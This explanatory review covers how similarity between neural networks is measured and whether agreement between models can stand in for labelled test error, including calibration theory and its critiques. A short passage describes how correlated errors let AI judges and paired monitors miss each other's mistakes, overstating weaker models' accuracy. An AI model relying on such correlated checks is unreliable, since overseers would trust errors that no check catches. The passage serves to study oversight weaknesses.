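# Whether similar neural networks generalise alike, and when similarity can replace labelled tests

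## The question and the ideas it rests on

A neural network is a computer program whose answers depend on a large set of numbers called weights. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the program answers most of its training examples correctly. Training is partly random, so two networks trained on the same examples end up with different weights. They still often give the same answers, including some of the same wrong ones. People who test neural networks would like to use this similarity to judge a network they cannot test directly from others they have already tested.

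Suppose a team has a new image classifier, a network that sorts pictures into categories such as "dog" and "cat". The team has plenty of pictures from the place where it will use the classifier, but nobody has labelled them with what they show. It also has five older classifiers for the same task, all thoroughly tested. The new classifier is the model under test, and the older ones are reference models. How much can the team learn about the model under test from the reference models' results?

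Pham, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Evaluate*, ask nearly this question, both for image classifiers and for models that turn plain-language questions into database queries. They also explain why a team might not label the data by hand. Experts may cost too much, the data may change faster than anyone can annotate it, or privacy rules may keep annotators from seeing it. They expect that specialists would need weeks to write the correct queries for a company's internal database.

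### Terms

A label is the correct answer for an input, and usually a person supplies it. Test error is the share of inputs not used in training on which a network's answer differs from the label, and accuracy is the remaining share. A network generalises well if its test error is low. Testers cannot compute test error directly without labels, so they look for a proxy, a quantity they can measure instead.

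A training run is the full process that turns random starting weights into a finished network. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in that run, mainly the starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing only the seed produces a different network, often of about the same quality. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 classifiers of medical images in groups of 50. Within a group, the networks differed only in the random starting weights of their last layer. In the main experiments, which covered 1,000 of these networks, statistical tests could distinguish only two from the most accurate network in their group. Networks in the same group still gave different answers for some patients. The 50 networks were not unanimous on 1.2% of the images in one group trained on blood-cell images, and on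 half the images in one trained on breast ultrasound. There were also images that every network in a group got wrong.

In one of the ultrasound groups called "indistinguishable", measured accuracies still differed by up to 16%, but there were too few test images to rule out luck. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) supports luck as the explanation for many networks, because their accuracy varies from run to run on any particular test set but varies little over the whole population of inputs from which the test set comes. One large language model, BERT-Large, was an exception, as its runs really did differ in quality.

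Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car used at night, in rain and in unusual traffic. Labelling data from every such setting is slow and expensive, and accuracy on familiar data is generally a poor guide to accuracy after a shift. The team with the new classifier therefore cannot assume that an old test score holds for its new pictures, even for the classifier that was tested.

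An ensemble is a group of trained networks that pool their answers, for instance by voting. If 80 of 100 networks answer "dog", the ensemble's confidence in "dog" is 80%. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the frequency of correct answers. A well-calibrated ensemble is right on about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) review earlier work which found that single networks tend to be overconfident, while ensembles of separately trained networks tend to be well calibrated. They prove that good calibration links the disagreement between networks to their test error, so calibration matters for testing without labels.

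Correlation measures, on a scale from -1 to 1, how closely two quantities rise and fall together. To correlate two networks' mistakes, we score each picture 1 if a network fails on it and 0 if not, giving one column of scores per network. The correlation between the columns is zero if the networks fail on the same pictures only as often as expected by chance, and positive if they do so more often.

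Rank correlation compares the order of two quantities' values and ignores their sizes. Kendall's tau, a common version, counts the pairs of items that both quantities put in the same order, subtracts the pairs they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. Suppose the team ranks its five reference models by resemblance to the new classifier, and later ranks them by how many of the new classifier's faults their old tests expose. Five models form ten pairs, so if the rankings agree on eight pairs and conflict on two, tau is (8 − 2)/10, or 0.6. A high tau is enough for picking the most useful reference model but not for estimating an error rate, since a proxy can put every model in the right order and still be far off on every value.

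### The intuition

In *GIST*, Tambon, Khomh and Antoniol (2023) state the idea behind much of this work, reasoning that the more knowledge two networks share, the more similarly they should generalise. They extend this idea to test generators, which are programs that alter existing inputs or create new ones to find cases a given network gets wrong. Because the network guides the search, running the same generator on two similar networks should, to some extent, produce similar inputs. They therefore test the hypothesis that the more similar two networks are, the more the properties of their generated test sets overlap.

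There was already some support for the general idea. Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, trained many copies of the same network and tracked how each copy did on each picture. The copies learned the examples in a similar order, and at any given stage they mostly failed on the same ones. Networks of different designs also followed a similar order, though the stronger designs went on to learn examples that the weaker ones had not. But on some purpose-built artificial image sets, networks of a single design learned the examples in different orders depending on the seed. So the similarity seems to come from the data and the networks together, and a tester cannot assume it on an unusual task.

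The intuition has also misled people about how often networks disagree. Jiang and Baek (2022), in *Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement*, describe the same reasoning, that two networks that see the same data should learn similar things and therefore make similar errors, so they should disagree less often than they err. But the pairs Jiang and Baek trained disagreed about as often as they erred.

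"Knowledge" is a loose term, and nobody measures it directly, so researchers compare either networks' answers (functional similarity) or their internal activity (representational similarity). Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, point out that matching answers establish little about what goes on inside. For example, the sorting programs Quicksort and Mergesort return identical output by different methods. Making similar errors is therefore necessary but not sufficient for two systems to share a strategy.

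### Three claims inside the intuition

"Generalise similarly" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for each differs. Similar networks might have similar error rates, fail on the same inputs, or fail in the same way, either by giving the same wrong answer or by having the same kind of fault.

A toy example shows how they differ. Four networks classify ten pictures as dog, cat or fox. Pictures 1 and 2 show dogs, and pictures 9 and 10 show foxes.

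| Network | Pictures it gets wrong | Its answer on those pictures | Test error | Disagreement with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | cat | 20% | – |
| B | 9 and 10 | dog | 20% | 40% |
| C | 1 and 2 | fox | 20% | 20% |
| D | 1 and 2 | cat | 20% | 0% |

All four are 80% accurate, but A and B share no errors. C fails where A fails but gives different wrong answers, and D can't be told apart from A by its answers. The same can happen at larger scale. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) note in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that two models with 50% accuracy may misclassify completely different samples.

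Taken strictly, each claim implies the one before it, but not the reverse. Networks that give the same wrong answers on the same inputs must fail on the same inputs, and networks that fail on exactly the same inputs must have equal error rates. Matching error rates therefore don't show that two networks fail on the same inputs. Geirhos and colleagues built their measure of "error consistency" to distinguish networks that fail on the same inputs from networks that only make a similar number of errors.

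That measure records only whether each answer is right or wrong, so it treats C and D as equally close to A. Goel and colleagues object that it counts two models that are always wrong as perfectly consistent, even if they never give the same wrong answer. This matters a good deal when there are more than two categories, but not when there are two, because then there is only one way to be wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at 71 language models (networks that read and write text) answering questions with three wrong options each. When two models both missed a question, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time on average, compared with one third for random choice.

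A looser sense of "the same way" does not fit the ordering. Tambon and colleagues group failing inputs into fault types, sets of failures that appear to have a common cause. A hundred pictures of dogs that a network misclassifies as cats might amount to a single fault type, and a test set that exposed only that type would be poor however many failures it produced. Two networks could share this fault type without failing on any of the same pictures.

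### Three uses of similarity

Testers have wanted to use similarity between models instead of labels to estimate an error rate, to choose which existing tests or unlabelled inputs to spend effort on, and to judge whether a second model would catch the first one's mistakes. Similarity helps with the first two tasks, but it makes the second model less likely to catch the first one's mistakes.

The team needs only the weakest of the claims to estimate an error rate. In the toy case, anyone who knew A's test error and assumed the others had the same error would be right about all three, including B. Pham and colleagues automate a more careful version of this. Their system uses a pool of reference models with known accuracy to learn how accuracy changes as the data shift, then predicts the accuracy of a model outside the pool.

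Jiang and colleagues instead train a second network with a new seed and use the rate at which the two disagree as the error estimate. This fails when the networks are too similar. A and D never disagree, so the method would estimate their error as zero when it is 20%. A and B disagree on 40% of the pictures, so the estimate would be twice their true error. The method works when the networks' errors overlap by the right amount, which calibration guarantees. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, doubt that a tester can rely on that guarantee in practice. An ensemble's calibration can get worse as disagreement grows, which is when a warning would be most useful, and checking calibration on new data requires labels.

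Equal error rates are not enough for choosing tests. Pictures 1 and 2, which the team knows to be hard for A, would expose faults in C and D but none in B. GIST uses similarity for this purpose, picking test sets made for reference models and running them on a new one. *MetaSel* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues, 2025) addresses a related problem, in which a team can label only a few per cent of its pictures and wants to find as many failures as possible among them. The model under test is a fine-tuned network, meaning an existing "parent" network that has been trained further for a new setting. The two networks behave alike on many inputs, which *MetaSel* attributes to knowledge carried over from the parent. Because they are generally similar, a difference between them on a particular input makes an error more likely, so those inputs are the ones to label first. Across 68 fine-tuned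 image classifiers and labelling budgets of 1% to 10%, this approach found more failures than ten competing methods, with average gains of 28% to 56% over the usual runner-up.

The opposite holds when the team wants a second classifier to check A by running alongside it and raising an alarm whenever the two disagree. B is then an excellent choice and D is useless, although D is the network most similar to A. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) shows how much this matters for two models that judge whether claims are true. Suppose one wrongly accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim in 10% × 5% = 0.5% of cases, and disagreement exposes nine tenths of the better model's errors. If the weaker model makes every error the better one makes, both accept 5% of the false claims,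 and disagreement exposes none of the better model's errors. Each model's accuracy is the same in both situations, so a team cannot tell from accuracy alone which situation it is in.

This matters beyond image classifiers because developers now routinely use one language model to grade another. Kim and colleagues found that a model judge overstates the accuracy of weaker models, since it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. Adding judges helps less than their number suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

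## How similarity between two networks is measured

Using similarity for any of these purposes requires quantifying it, and there is no standard way to do so. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2025) defines 53 measures. Tambon and colleagues tried six of them in GIST: accuracy, disagreement and J divergence, which compare the networks' answers, and PWCCA, CKA and Procrustes distance, which compare their internal activity. The choice matters because two networks can be nearly identical by one measure and far apart by another.

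### Comparing answers

Suppose models A and B each answer 100 questions, and every question has one right option and three wrong ones.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 70 | 10 |
| A wrong | 10 | 10 |

On 6 of the 10 questions that both get wrong, they pick the same wrong option.

The simplest measure is the accuracy gap, the absolute difference between the two networks' accuracies. A and B each answer 80 questions correctly, so the gap is zero, even though on 20 questions one is right and the other is wrong.

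The disagreement rate is the share of inputs on which two models give different answers. A and B give the same answer on 70 + 6 = 76 questions, so they disagree on 24%. Whether that is high depends on the models' accuracy, because two nearly perfect models can rarely disagree. If their error rates are e₁ and e₂, the disagreement rate must lie between |e₁ − e₂| and e₁ + e₂ (or 100%, if the sum is larger). For A and B, that range is 0% to 40%. One correction that Klabunde and colleagues describe rescales this range to run from 0 to 1, which gives 24/40, or 0.6. Another divides the disagreement rate by one model's error rate, which gives 24/20, or 1.2. On this second scale, a value of 1 means that the models disagree as often as one of them errs, which is roughly what Jiang and Baek found for their retrained pairs.

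Disagreement depends only on each model's top answer. Most classifiers also produce a probability for every option, and the J divergence compares those probabilities. For a single input it is

J = Σ (p − q) · ln(p/q)

where p and q are the probabilities that the two models give to an option, and the sum runs over all the options. The score for a pair of models is the average over inputs, and it is zero if their probabilities always match. Another name for it is symmetric KL divergence. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, but its value depends on which set comes first, so J adds the values for both orders.

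An example from Goel and colleagues shows why it helps to compare models' probabilities as well as their answers. If one model gives two options 49% and 51%, and another gives them 51% and 49%, the models pick different answers although their probabilities barely differ. If one model gives 99% and 1%, and another gives 51% and 49%, they pick the same answer, but the first is nearly certain and the second is almost guessing. The disagreement rate is 100% for the first pair and 0% for the second, whereas the J divergence is about 0.002 for the first pair and 2.2 for the second.

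J has no upper limit. It becomes infinite if only one of the models gives an option zero probability, so a few overconfident answers can dominate the average J. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing each model's probabilities with the average of the two models' probabilities.

Some functional measures also alter the inputs. To measure adversarial transferability, a researcher takes inputs that both networks classify correctly, changes each one slightly until one network misclassifies it, and counts how often the other network misclassifies it too. This is close to what a team wants to know when it hopes to reuse old tests. But the full measure requires altered inputs made for both networks, so the team would still have to generate new tests for the model under test.

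### Correcting for chance

Two models can agree often just because both are usually right, or because both favour the same answers. Several measures subtract the agreement expected by chance. They share the form

(observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

and differ in what they count as agreement and what they expect by chance. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

Cohen's kappa comes from research on whether human raters agree. It calculates the agreement expected by chance from how often each model gives each answer. If A and B both choose each of the four options a quarter of the time, chance agreement is 25%, and kappa is (0.76 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.68. Most of this apparently strong similarity comes from accuracy. Two models that are each 80% accurate, with unrelated errors, would agree on about 65% of these questions and score 0.54. Goel and colleagues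 therefore list Cohen's kappa among the measures that do not adjust for accuracy.

Error consistency, the measure that Geirhos and colleagues built on Cohen's kappa, does adjust for it. It counts two models as agreeing on a question if both are right or both are wrong. The expected agreement is

acc₁ · acc₂ + (1 − acc₁)(1 − acc₂)

where acc₁ and acc₂ are the accuracies. A and B are both right on 70 questions and both wrong on 10, so the observed figure is 0.80. The expected figure is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and error consistency is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.375. Geirhos and colleagues interpret a positive value as a sign of similar strategies and a negative value as a sign of opposite ones. The correction is large for good models. By chance alone, two models with 90% accuracy would be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions, compared with 50% for two models with 50% accuracy.

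Error consistency doesn't account for which wrong answers the models give, so a tester can add the measure that Kim and colleagues used, the share of identical answers among the questions both models get wrong. For A and B it is 6 out of 10, or 60%, compared with 33% if they picked wrong answers at random. With only ten questions the figure is uncertain, since random picks would match on six or more about 8% of the time. The more accurate the models are, the fewer questions they both get wrong. The 33% baseline also assumes that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen, which is rarely true of real questions.

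CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement), from Goel and colleagues, combines these ideas. Its observed agreement is the average over questions of

Σ p₁(o) · p₂(o)

where p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities that the two models give to option o. This is how often the models would agree if each drew its answer at random according to its own probabilities. The expected agreement is

m₁ · m₂ + (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂) · 1/(k − 1)

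where m₁ and m₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and k is the number of options. (If k varies, the formula uses the average of 1/(k − 1) over the questions.) The final factor is the chance that two wrong answers match.

If only the chosen answers are available, CAPA assigns each a probability of 1. The observed agreement between A and B is then 0.76, the expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3 = 0.653, and CAPA is 0.31. It would rise to 0.42 if the models gave the same wrong answer on all ten joint failures, and fall to 0.13 if they never did. When each question has only two options, this version of CAPA equals error consistency.

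Because CAPA uses the probabilities a model gives to each option, a model can have a CAPA of zero with an exact copy of itself. This happens, for example, if the model gives the right option 80% on every question and splits the remaining 20% evenly among the three wrong options. Answers drawn at random from the two sets of probabilities would then match no more often than those of unrelated models. A low CAPA between two unsure models is therefore weak evidence that they differ. Using CAPA, Goel and colleagues found that language models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

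### Which measures need labels

Only a measure that needs no labels can serve as a proxy for test error.

| Measure | Value for A and B | Needs labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap | 0 | Yes |
| Disagreement rate | 24% | No |
| J divergence | Depends on the probabilities | No |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.68 | No |
| Error consistency | 0.375 | Yes |
| Same answer when both err | 60% | Yes |
| CAPA | 0.31 | Only for the expected agreement |

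Every measure here that isolates shared errors needs labels. Without them, a tester who compares A and B can count 76 matching answers and 24 differing ones, but can't tell how many of the 76 are wrong.

Some of these measures need fewer labels than others. To compute the share of identical answers when both models err, a tester has to know which questions each model got wrong. CAPA's observed agreement needs no labels, and in the version that uses only the models' chosen answers, the expected agreement depends only on the two accuracies and the number of options. A tester who already knew both accuracies could therefore compute this version of CAPA on unlabelled questions. The same is true of error consistency on two-option tasks, where two models give the same answer exactly when both are right or both are wrong. But the tester is usually trying to find out the accuracy of the model under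 test, so in practice error consistency and CAPA are more useful for studying reference models, whose labelled results already exist, than for judging a new one.

This leaves the disagreement rate, Cohen's kappa and the divergences as label-free candidates, along with the measures of internal activity.

### Comparing internal activity

A network processes an input in a series of layers. Each layer consists of neurons, which each output a number called an activation. To compare a layer of one network with a layer of another, a researcher runs the same inputs through both networks and records the two layers' activations in two tables, R and R′. Each table has one row per input and one column per neuron.

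The rows of the two tables correspond, because they belong to the same inputs, but the columns do not. The fifth neuron in one network has no particular connection to the fifth neuron in the other, so subtracting one table from the other would give a meaningless result. A measure has to ignore some differences between the tables, and the choice of which to ignore largely defines it. Klabunde and colleagues describe several candidates:

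- reordering the neurons
- rotating or mirroring the activations (an orthogonal transformation), which preserves all distances between inputs
- multiplying every activation by the same positive number
- adding a constant to each neuron's activations
- any reversible linear mixing of the neurons, which can stretch some directions more than others.

Researchers disagree about whether a similarity measure should ignore all reversible linear mixing of a layer's neurons. Raghu and colleagues argued that it should, according to Klabunde and colleagues, because the network's next layer could undo the mixing without changing the output. Kornblith and colleagues replied that training depends on such mixing. They added that if a layer has more neurons than there are inputs in the comparison, a measure that ignores the mixing will generally score any two networks as identical.

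**PWCCA** (projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis) looks for patterns that both layers contain. It finds a weighted sum of the neurons in R and a weighted sum of the neurons in R′ that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs, and records their correlation ρ₁. It then finds the best pair of sums uncorrelated with those, records ρ₂, and continues until it has one correlation for each neuron in the smaller layer. The score is a weighted average,

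PWCCA = Σ αᵢ · ρᵢ

where the weight αᵢ is larger if the i-th sum lines up closely with the actual neurons in R. (The weights add up to 1.) The score runs from 0 to 1, and 1 means equivalent.

Because the weights come from R alone, swapping the two networks can change the score. Added constants and uniform scaling in either network do not affect PWCCA. Nor does any reversible linear mixing of the neurons of R′, but mixing the neurons of R can change the weights. Under Klabunde and colleagues' formula, reordering the neurons does not affect PWCCA either, since it only changes the order in which the terms are added, but their overview table lists PWCCA as sensitive to neuron order.

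**CKA** (centred kernel alignment) avoids matching neurons altogether. For each network, it builds a table with a row and a column for every input, in which each entry records how similar the activations for two inputs are. It then measures how well the two tables match. In the common linear version, after subtracting each neuron's average, the score is

CKA = ‖RᵀR′‖² / (‖RᵀR‖ · ‖R′ᵀR′‖)

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. CKA also runs from 0 to 1. It ignores reordering, rotation, uniform scaling and added constants, but it does not ignore uneven stretching.

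**Orthogonal Procrustes distance** rotates or mirrors one table to fit the other as closely as possible and measures what is left over:

d = min ‖RQ − R′‖

where the minimum is over all rotations and reflections Q. Zero means a perfect fit, and larger values mean less similar layers. The distance ignores only reordering, rotation and reflection, unless the researcher first centres the tables and rescales them to a standard size.

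Comparing a small example layer with altered copies of itself shows the differences. The layer has two neurons, and its activations on four inputs are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1).

| Change to the copy | PWCCA | CKA | Procrustes distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons swapped | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Activations rotated by 45° | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 added to the first neuron | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| All activations tripled | 1 | 1 | 4 |
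| Only the second neuron tripled | 1 | 0.78 | 2.8 |

Centring and rescaling would reduce the distances of 2 and 4 to zero, and the distance of 2.8 to 0.46. A Procrustes distance therefore means little unless the researcher reports how they prepared the tables. The raw distance between two random sets of activations also grows with the number of neurons, so we can't compare distances for layers of different widths.

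None of these measures needs labels, but all of them need access to the network's internals, so they can't be used on models that a company offers only as an online service. Similarity in activity is also only loosely linked to similarity in behaviour. If two networks give different answers, their activity must differ in at least one layer, unless the final layer accounts for the whole difference. But identical answers don't imply similar activity, just as Quicksort and Mergesort produce the same sorted list through different steps. In the tests that Klabunde and colleagues review, no internal measure was consistently the best at predicting differences in behaviour.

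### Dependence on the inputs

Every score described so far depends on the inputs as well as the two networks, so changing the inputs can change the score even if the networks stay the same.

Suppose a tester removes 50 very easy questions from the 70 that A and B both get right. Each model is now right on 30 of the remaining 50, and the disagreement rate doubles from 24% to 48%. Error consistency corrects for accuracy, but it still falls from 0.375 to 0.17 because the expected agreement is calculated as if all questions were equally hard. If a test mixes easy and hard questions, any two competent models will tend to succeed and fail together, and the formula counts this as similarity between them. Only the share of identical answers when both err is unchanged, at 60%, because the removed questions included no errors.

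Internal measures can also rate two networks as similar when they have not learned the same thing. Klabunde and colleagues describe an experiment in which two untrained, random networks received higher scores on CKA, an internal measure, than two networks trained for the same task. Early layers tend to reproduce the similarities among the input images, so two layers can match without either having learned anything. Features that occur together can also raise similarity scores. Photographs of faces contain both hair and eyes, so a network that relies on hair and one that relies on eyes may look alike. To test this effect, researchers built artificial images that produced the same activity in one network as the originals but no longer had the usual features together. The network's measured similarity to another network then dropped sharply.

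Similarity scores also depend on the number of inputs. In a comparison of two image classifiers, a measure related to the Procrustes distance made them look more similar when there were few inputs relative to the number of neurons. The score settled only as the researchers added more inputs. Moving the activations for a single input far enough from the rest can also bring the CKA between two otherwise identical layers close to zero, even if the categories remain just as easy to tell apart.

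*Rashomon Alignment* (Santos, van der Putten and colleagues, 2026) measures the similarity of two models by their agreement, which is the probability that they give the same answer to an input drawn from a reference distribution Q. The paper defines two versions, which differ in Q. Distributional alignment uses the distribution of real data, so a tester can estimate it from an ordinary test set. Geometric alignment weights every part of the input space equally, and the tester estimates it from artificial inputs spread evenly over that space.

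Agreement on test data and agreement across the whole input space can differ widely. Santos and colleagues compared heavily simplified decision trees, which classify inputs by applying a series of yes-or-no rules, with full-sized ones on 92 datasets. The two kinds of agreement had a correlation of 0.745, but the trees generally agreed more on real data than across the whole space. On several datasets they agreed on more than 80% of the test data and less than 30% of the space. A tester who relied on the test data would not have known how differently the trees could behave after a distribution shift.

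Neither version can replace a comparison of accuracy. In one of Santos and colleagues' artificial examples, two classifiers were both 94% accurate but agreed on only 45% of the space. In another, two classifiers agreed on 95% of the space but differed in accuracy by 12 percentage points, because a large share of the test points fell in the thin bands where they disagreed.

None of the 92 datasets combined high agreement across the space with low agreement on real data. Santos and colleagues explain this by saying that models which agree across the whole space must also agree on any sample from it. That is true only if the agreement is complete. Two models that agree on 95% of the space could disagree on every real input if those inputs all lay in the other 5%.

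Geometric alignment is also hard to apply to images. The datasets in the study had between 4 and 649 features, whereas even a small photograph has thousands of pixel values. Nearly all possible combinations of those values look like static, so agreement over all of them would reveal little about photographs. For the team with the new classifier, its own unlabelled pictures are a better choice of Q, and disagreement on them is the most relevant label-free comparison available.

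### Comparing networks without any data

Sometimes no suitable inputs are available. An investigator who suspects that a company has stolen a network may have the files for both networks but not their training data, and may not even know what the networks do. *Black Boxes, White Noise* (Farmahinifarahani and Lopes, 2023) tested whether random numbers could serve as inputs instead.

Researchers collected 56,355 classifiers from the code-sharing site GitHub and trained reference networks on five datasets, including handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They then compared each reference network with downloaded networks that had compatible inputs and outputs, making 1,037 comparisons with each of three measures. To check the results, they ran the downloaded networks on the reference network's real test data. They counted a downloaded network as similar to the reference network if its accuracy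 on that data was above 65%, and as different if it was below 50%.

The most accurate measure was Spearman's rank correlation. For each category, it ranks the random inputs by the probability each network assigns and correlates the two rankings, then averages the results over categories. It classified 94% of the pairs correctly, compared with 83% for canonical correlation and 76% for the share of identical answers. Canonical correlation wrongly classified 19 pairs as similar, compared with three for Spearman's. This fits a warning from Klabunde and colleagues against using representational measures on outputs. A measure that ignores the order of the columns cannot distinguish a network that answers "dog" from one that answers "cat" on the same pictures.

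The share of identical answers can mislead on random inputs, because networks often give a few answers much more than the rest. One digit classifier answered "5" far more often than anything else and hardly ever answered "0" or "8". Two networks with the same most common answer would often agree for that reason alone, and two with different ones would rarely agree even if they did the same job. Farmahinifarahani and Lopes therefore selected random inputs on which the reference network gave every answer equally often. With ten categories, chance agreement is then 10%, and they counted two networks as similar if they agreed on at least 18% of the inputs.

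Two networks that meet that threshold, by agreeing on 18% of random inputs, were probably built for the same task, but they could have very different error rates on real inputs. The method also worked poorly when the networks had different designs. One reference network was convolutional, a design that scans an image in small patches, and nearly all the networks it was compared with used other designs. On real digits, 41 of those networks did the same job as the reference network. On random inputs, canonical correlation and Spearman's measure identified none of the 41 as similar, and the share of identical answers identified 12.

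## Theory: what agreement implies about error

Two models with the same test error e, where e is at most one half, can have a disagreement rate anywhere from 0 to 2e. At least one model must be wrong wherever they differ, so a team that observes a disagreement rate of 30% can conclude that the models' average error is at least 15%. The team cannot set a useful upper limit on that error, because two models that agree may both be wrong.

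To get from agreement to an error rate, a tester has to know how often the models fail together. If there are only two possible answers, two models agree when both are right or both are wrong. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, therefore write the agreement rate as

a₁₂ = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁₂

where e₁ and e₂ are the two error rates and e₁₂ is the share of inputs that both models get wrong. Without labels, the tester can measure only a₁₂.

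Adding more models does not solve the problem. N models have 2ᴺ − 1 unknown error rates, one for each model and a joint rate for each group of two or more, but only 2ᴺ − N − 1 agreement rates. There are therefore N fewer equations than unknowns, and some of the equations are redundant. With three models, for example, the three pairwise agreement rates already determine how often all three agree.

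Estimating error from agreement requires a further assumption. Researchers have mainly assumed either that an ensemble of the models is calibrated or that the models' errors are independent. If two equally accurate models disagree on 32% of inputs in a task with two possible answers, each model's error is 32% under calibration and 20% under independence.

### Calibrated ensembles

Jiang and colleagues proved a theorem about repeated runs of one training procedure. If the procedure were run a huge number of times with different seeds, the resulting networks would form an ensemble. The ensemble's confidence in an answer is again the share of networks that give it.

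Suppose the possible answers are 0 and 1, and consider all the inputs on which a share q of the networks answers 0. Two networks picked at random disagree on such an input if one answers 0 and the other answers 1. The probability of this is

q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).

Suppose that on each input in a group, a share q of the ensemble's networks answer 0 and the rest answer 1. If the ensemble is calibrated, the correct answer is 0 for a share q of these inputs, and a randomly picked network gets each of those wrong with probability 1 − q. The correct answer is 1 for the remaining share, 1 − q, and the network gets each of those wrong with probability q. Its error rate is therefore q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q, which is also the rate at which two randomly picked networks disagree. This holds for every value of q, so the two rates are also equal across all inputs.

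With q = 0.8, disagreement and error are both 32%. If the labels change, the error changes, but disagreement stays at 32% because it depends only on the networks' answers.

| Share of labels that match the majority answer | Disagreement | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 32% | 23% |
| 80% (calibrated) | 32% | 32% |
| 60% | 32% | 44% |
| 30% | 32% | 62% |

If a share q of the networks give the majority answer and a share p of the labels match it, the error exceeds the disagreement by (q − p)(2q − 1). This gap is zero when the networks split evenly, whatever the labels are. It is largest when the networks are unanimous, because a wrong answer that every network gives adds to the error but not to the disagreement. Lockfisch and colleagues found examples of this in images that all 50 networks in a group got wrong.

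Jiang and colleagues also explain why a simpler account fails. Nakkiran and Bansal, who had earlier noticed that disagreement matched error, considered the possibility that every input is either easy, so that all networks get it right, or so hard that they all guess at random. Disagreement would then equal error on each input. But they found many inputs where disagreement was higher than error, and many where it was lower. Calibrated networks can differ in this way. When 80% of networks answer 0, the error is 20% on an input whose label is 0 and 80% on one whose label is 1. Calibration only requires the error to average 32%, the rate of disagreement, over all such inputs.

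With more than two possible answers, the theorem needs a broader definition of calibration. An ensemble has class-aggregated calibration if, for every confidence level q, a fraction q of the possible answers to which it gives that confidence, counted across all inputs, are correct. The usual calibration check covers only the most popular answer to each input, so an ensemble can pass it without having class-aggregated calibration.

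A random network picks the correct option with probability Σ n(q) · q · c(q), and two random networks agree with probability Σ n(q) · q · q. Subtracting gives

accuracy − agreement = Σ n(q) · q · (c(q) − q)

which is zero if the ensemble is calibrated. If it is not, the class-aggregated calibration error measures by how much it falls short:

CACE = Σ n(q) · |c(q) − q|

The gap between test error and disagreement is at most CACE, because q is never more than 1 and taking the absolute value of each term cannot make the sum smaller. This is essentially Kirsch and Gal's short proof, which replaces the longer original.

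The bound can be much larger than the gap. In the case where 60% of labels match the majority, the options with 80% confidence are correct 60% of the time and those with 20% confidence are correct 40% of the time. CACE is then 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, although the gap is only 0.12. Jiang and colleagues also found this with networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. When the networks differed only in their starting weights, the gap was 0.030 and CACE was 0.098. When they also had separate training data, the gap was 0.012 and CACE was 0.044. The bound was three to four times the gap in both cases, but it was lower where the gap was smaller.

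The theorem concerns the average over many pairs of networks, whereas a tester would usually train only one extra network. In the experiments just described, the disagreement of a single pair was usually close to the average, even though ensembles of two were badly calibrated, with a CACE above 0.4. Jiang and colleagues' theory doesn't explain why.

The theorem also applies only to networks from the same training procedure. The team with the new classifier could use it to compare retrained copies of that classifier, but not to compare the classifier with the five older ones. If one of the older classifiers made no errors, its disagreement rate with the new one would equal the new one's error rate, but its own error rate would be zero, so a single disagreement rate cannot estimate both error rates.

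### The circularity objection

Kirsch and Gal argue that the theorem is circular as a method of testing. The expected disagreement rate is computed without labels. It is the error the ensemble would have if its own confidence were accurate, so they call it the ensemble's "predicted error". Calibration is the assumption that this confidence is accurate, so the theorem amounts to the claim that the predicted error is correct if the confidence is accurate.

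The theorem therefore does not depend on having several networks. Jiang and colleagues point out that it applies to a single network with calibrated probabilities, if a tester draws two answers at random from those probabilities and compares them. They add that a tester with a calibrated ensemble could estimate its accuracy by averaging its confidence. The estimate is right because the confidence is accurate, and similarity between networks is only one way of measuring that confidence.

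Checking calibration on new data requires labels, and a tester who has labels could measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues concede this in the final version of their paper. According to Kirsch and Gal, they added the caveat after reading a draft of the criticism. Jiang and colleagues also suggest that a tester may be able to assume calibration when the new data resemble the training data.

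Kirsch and Gal trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and found that calibration got worse as disagreement grew. This happened both on more pictures from the same source and on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken pictures from another collection, ImageNet. Calibration was worse overall on CINIC-10, so a tester would have been wrong to assume that calibration measured on the familiar pictures would hold on the new ones.

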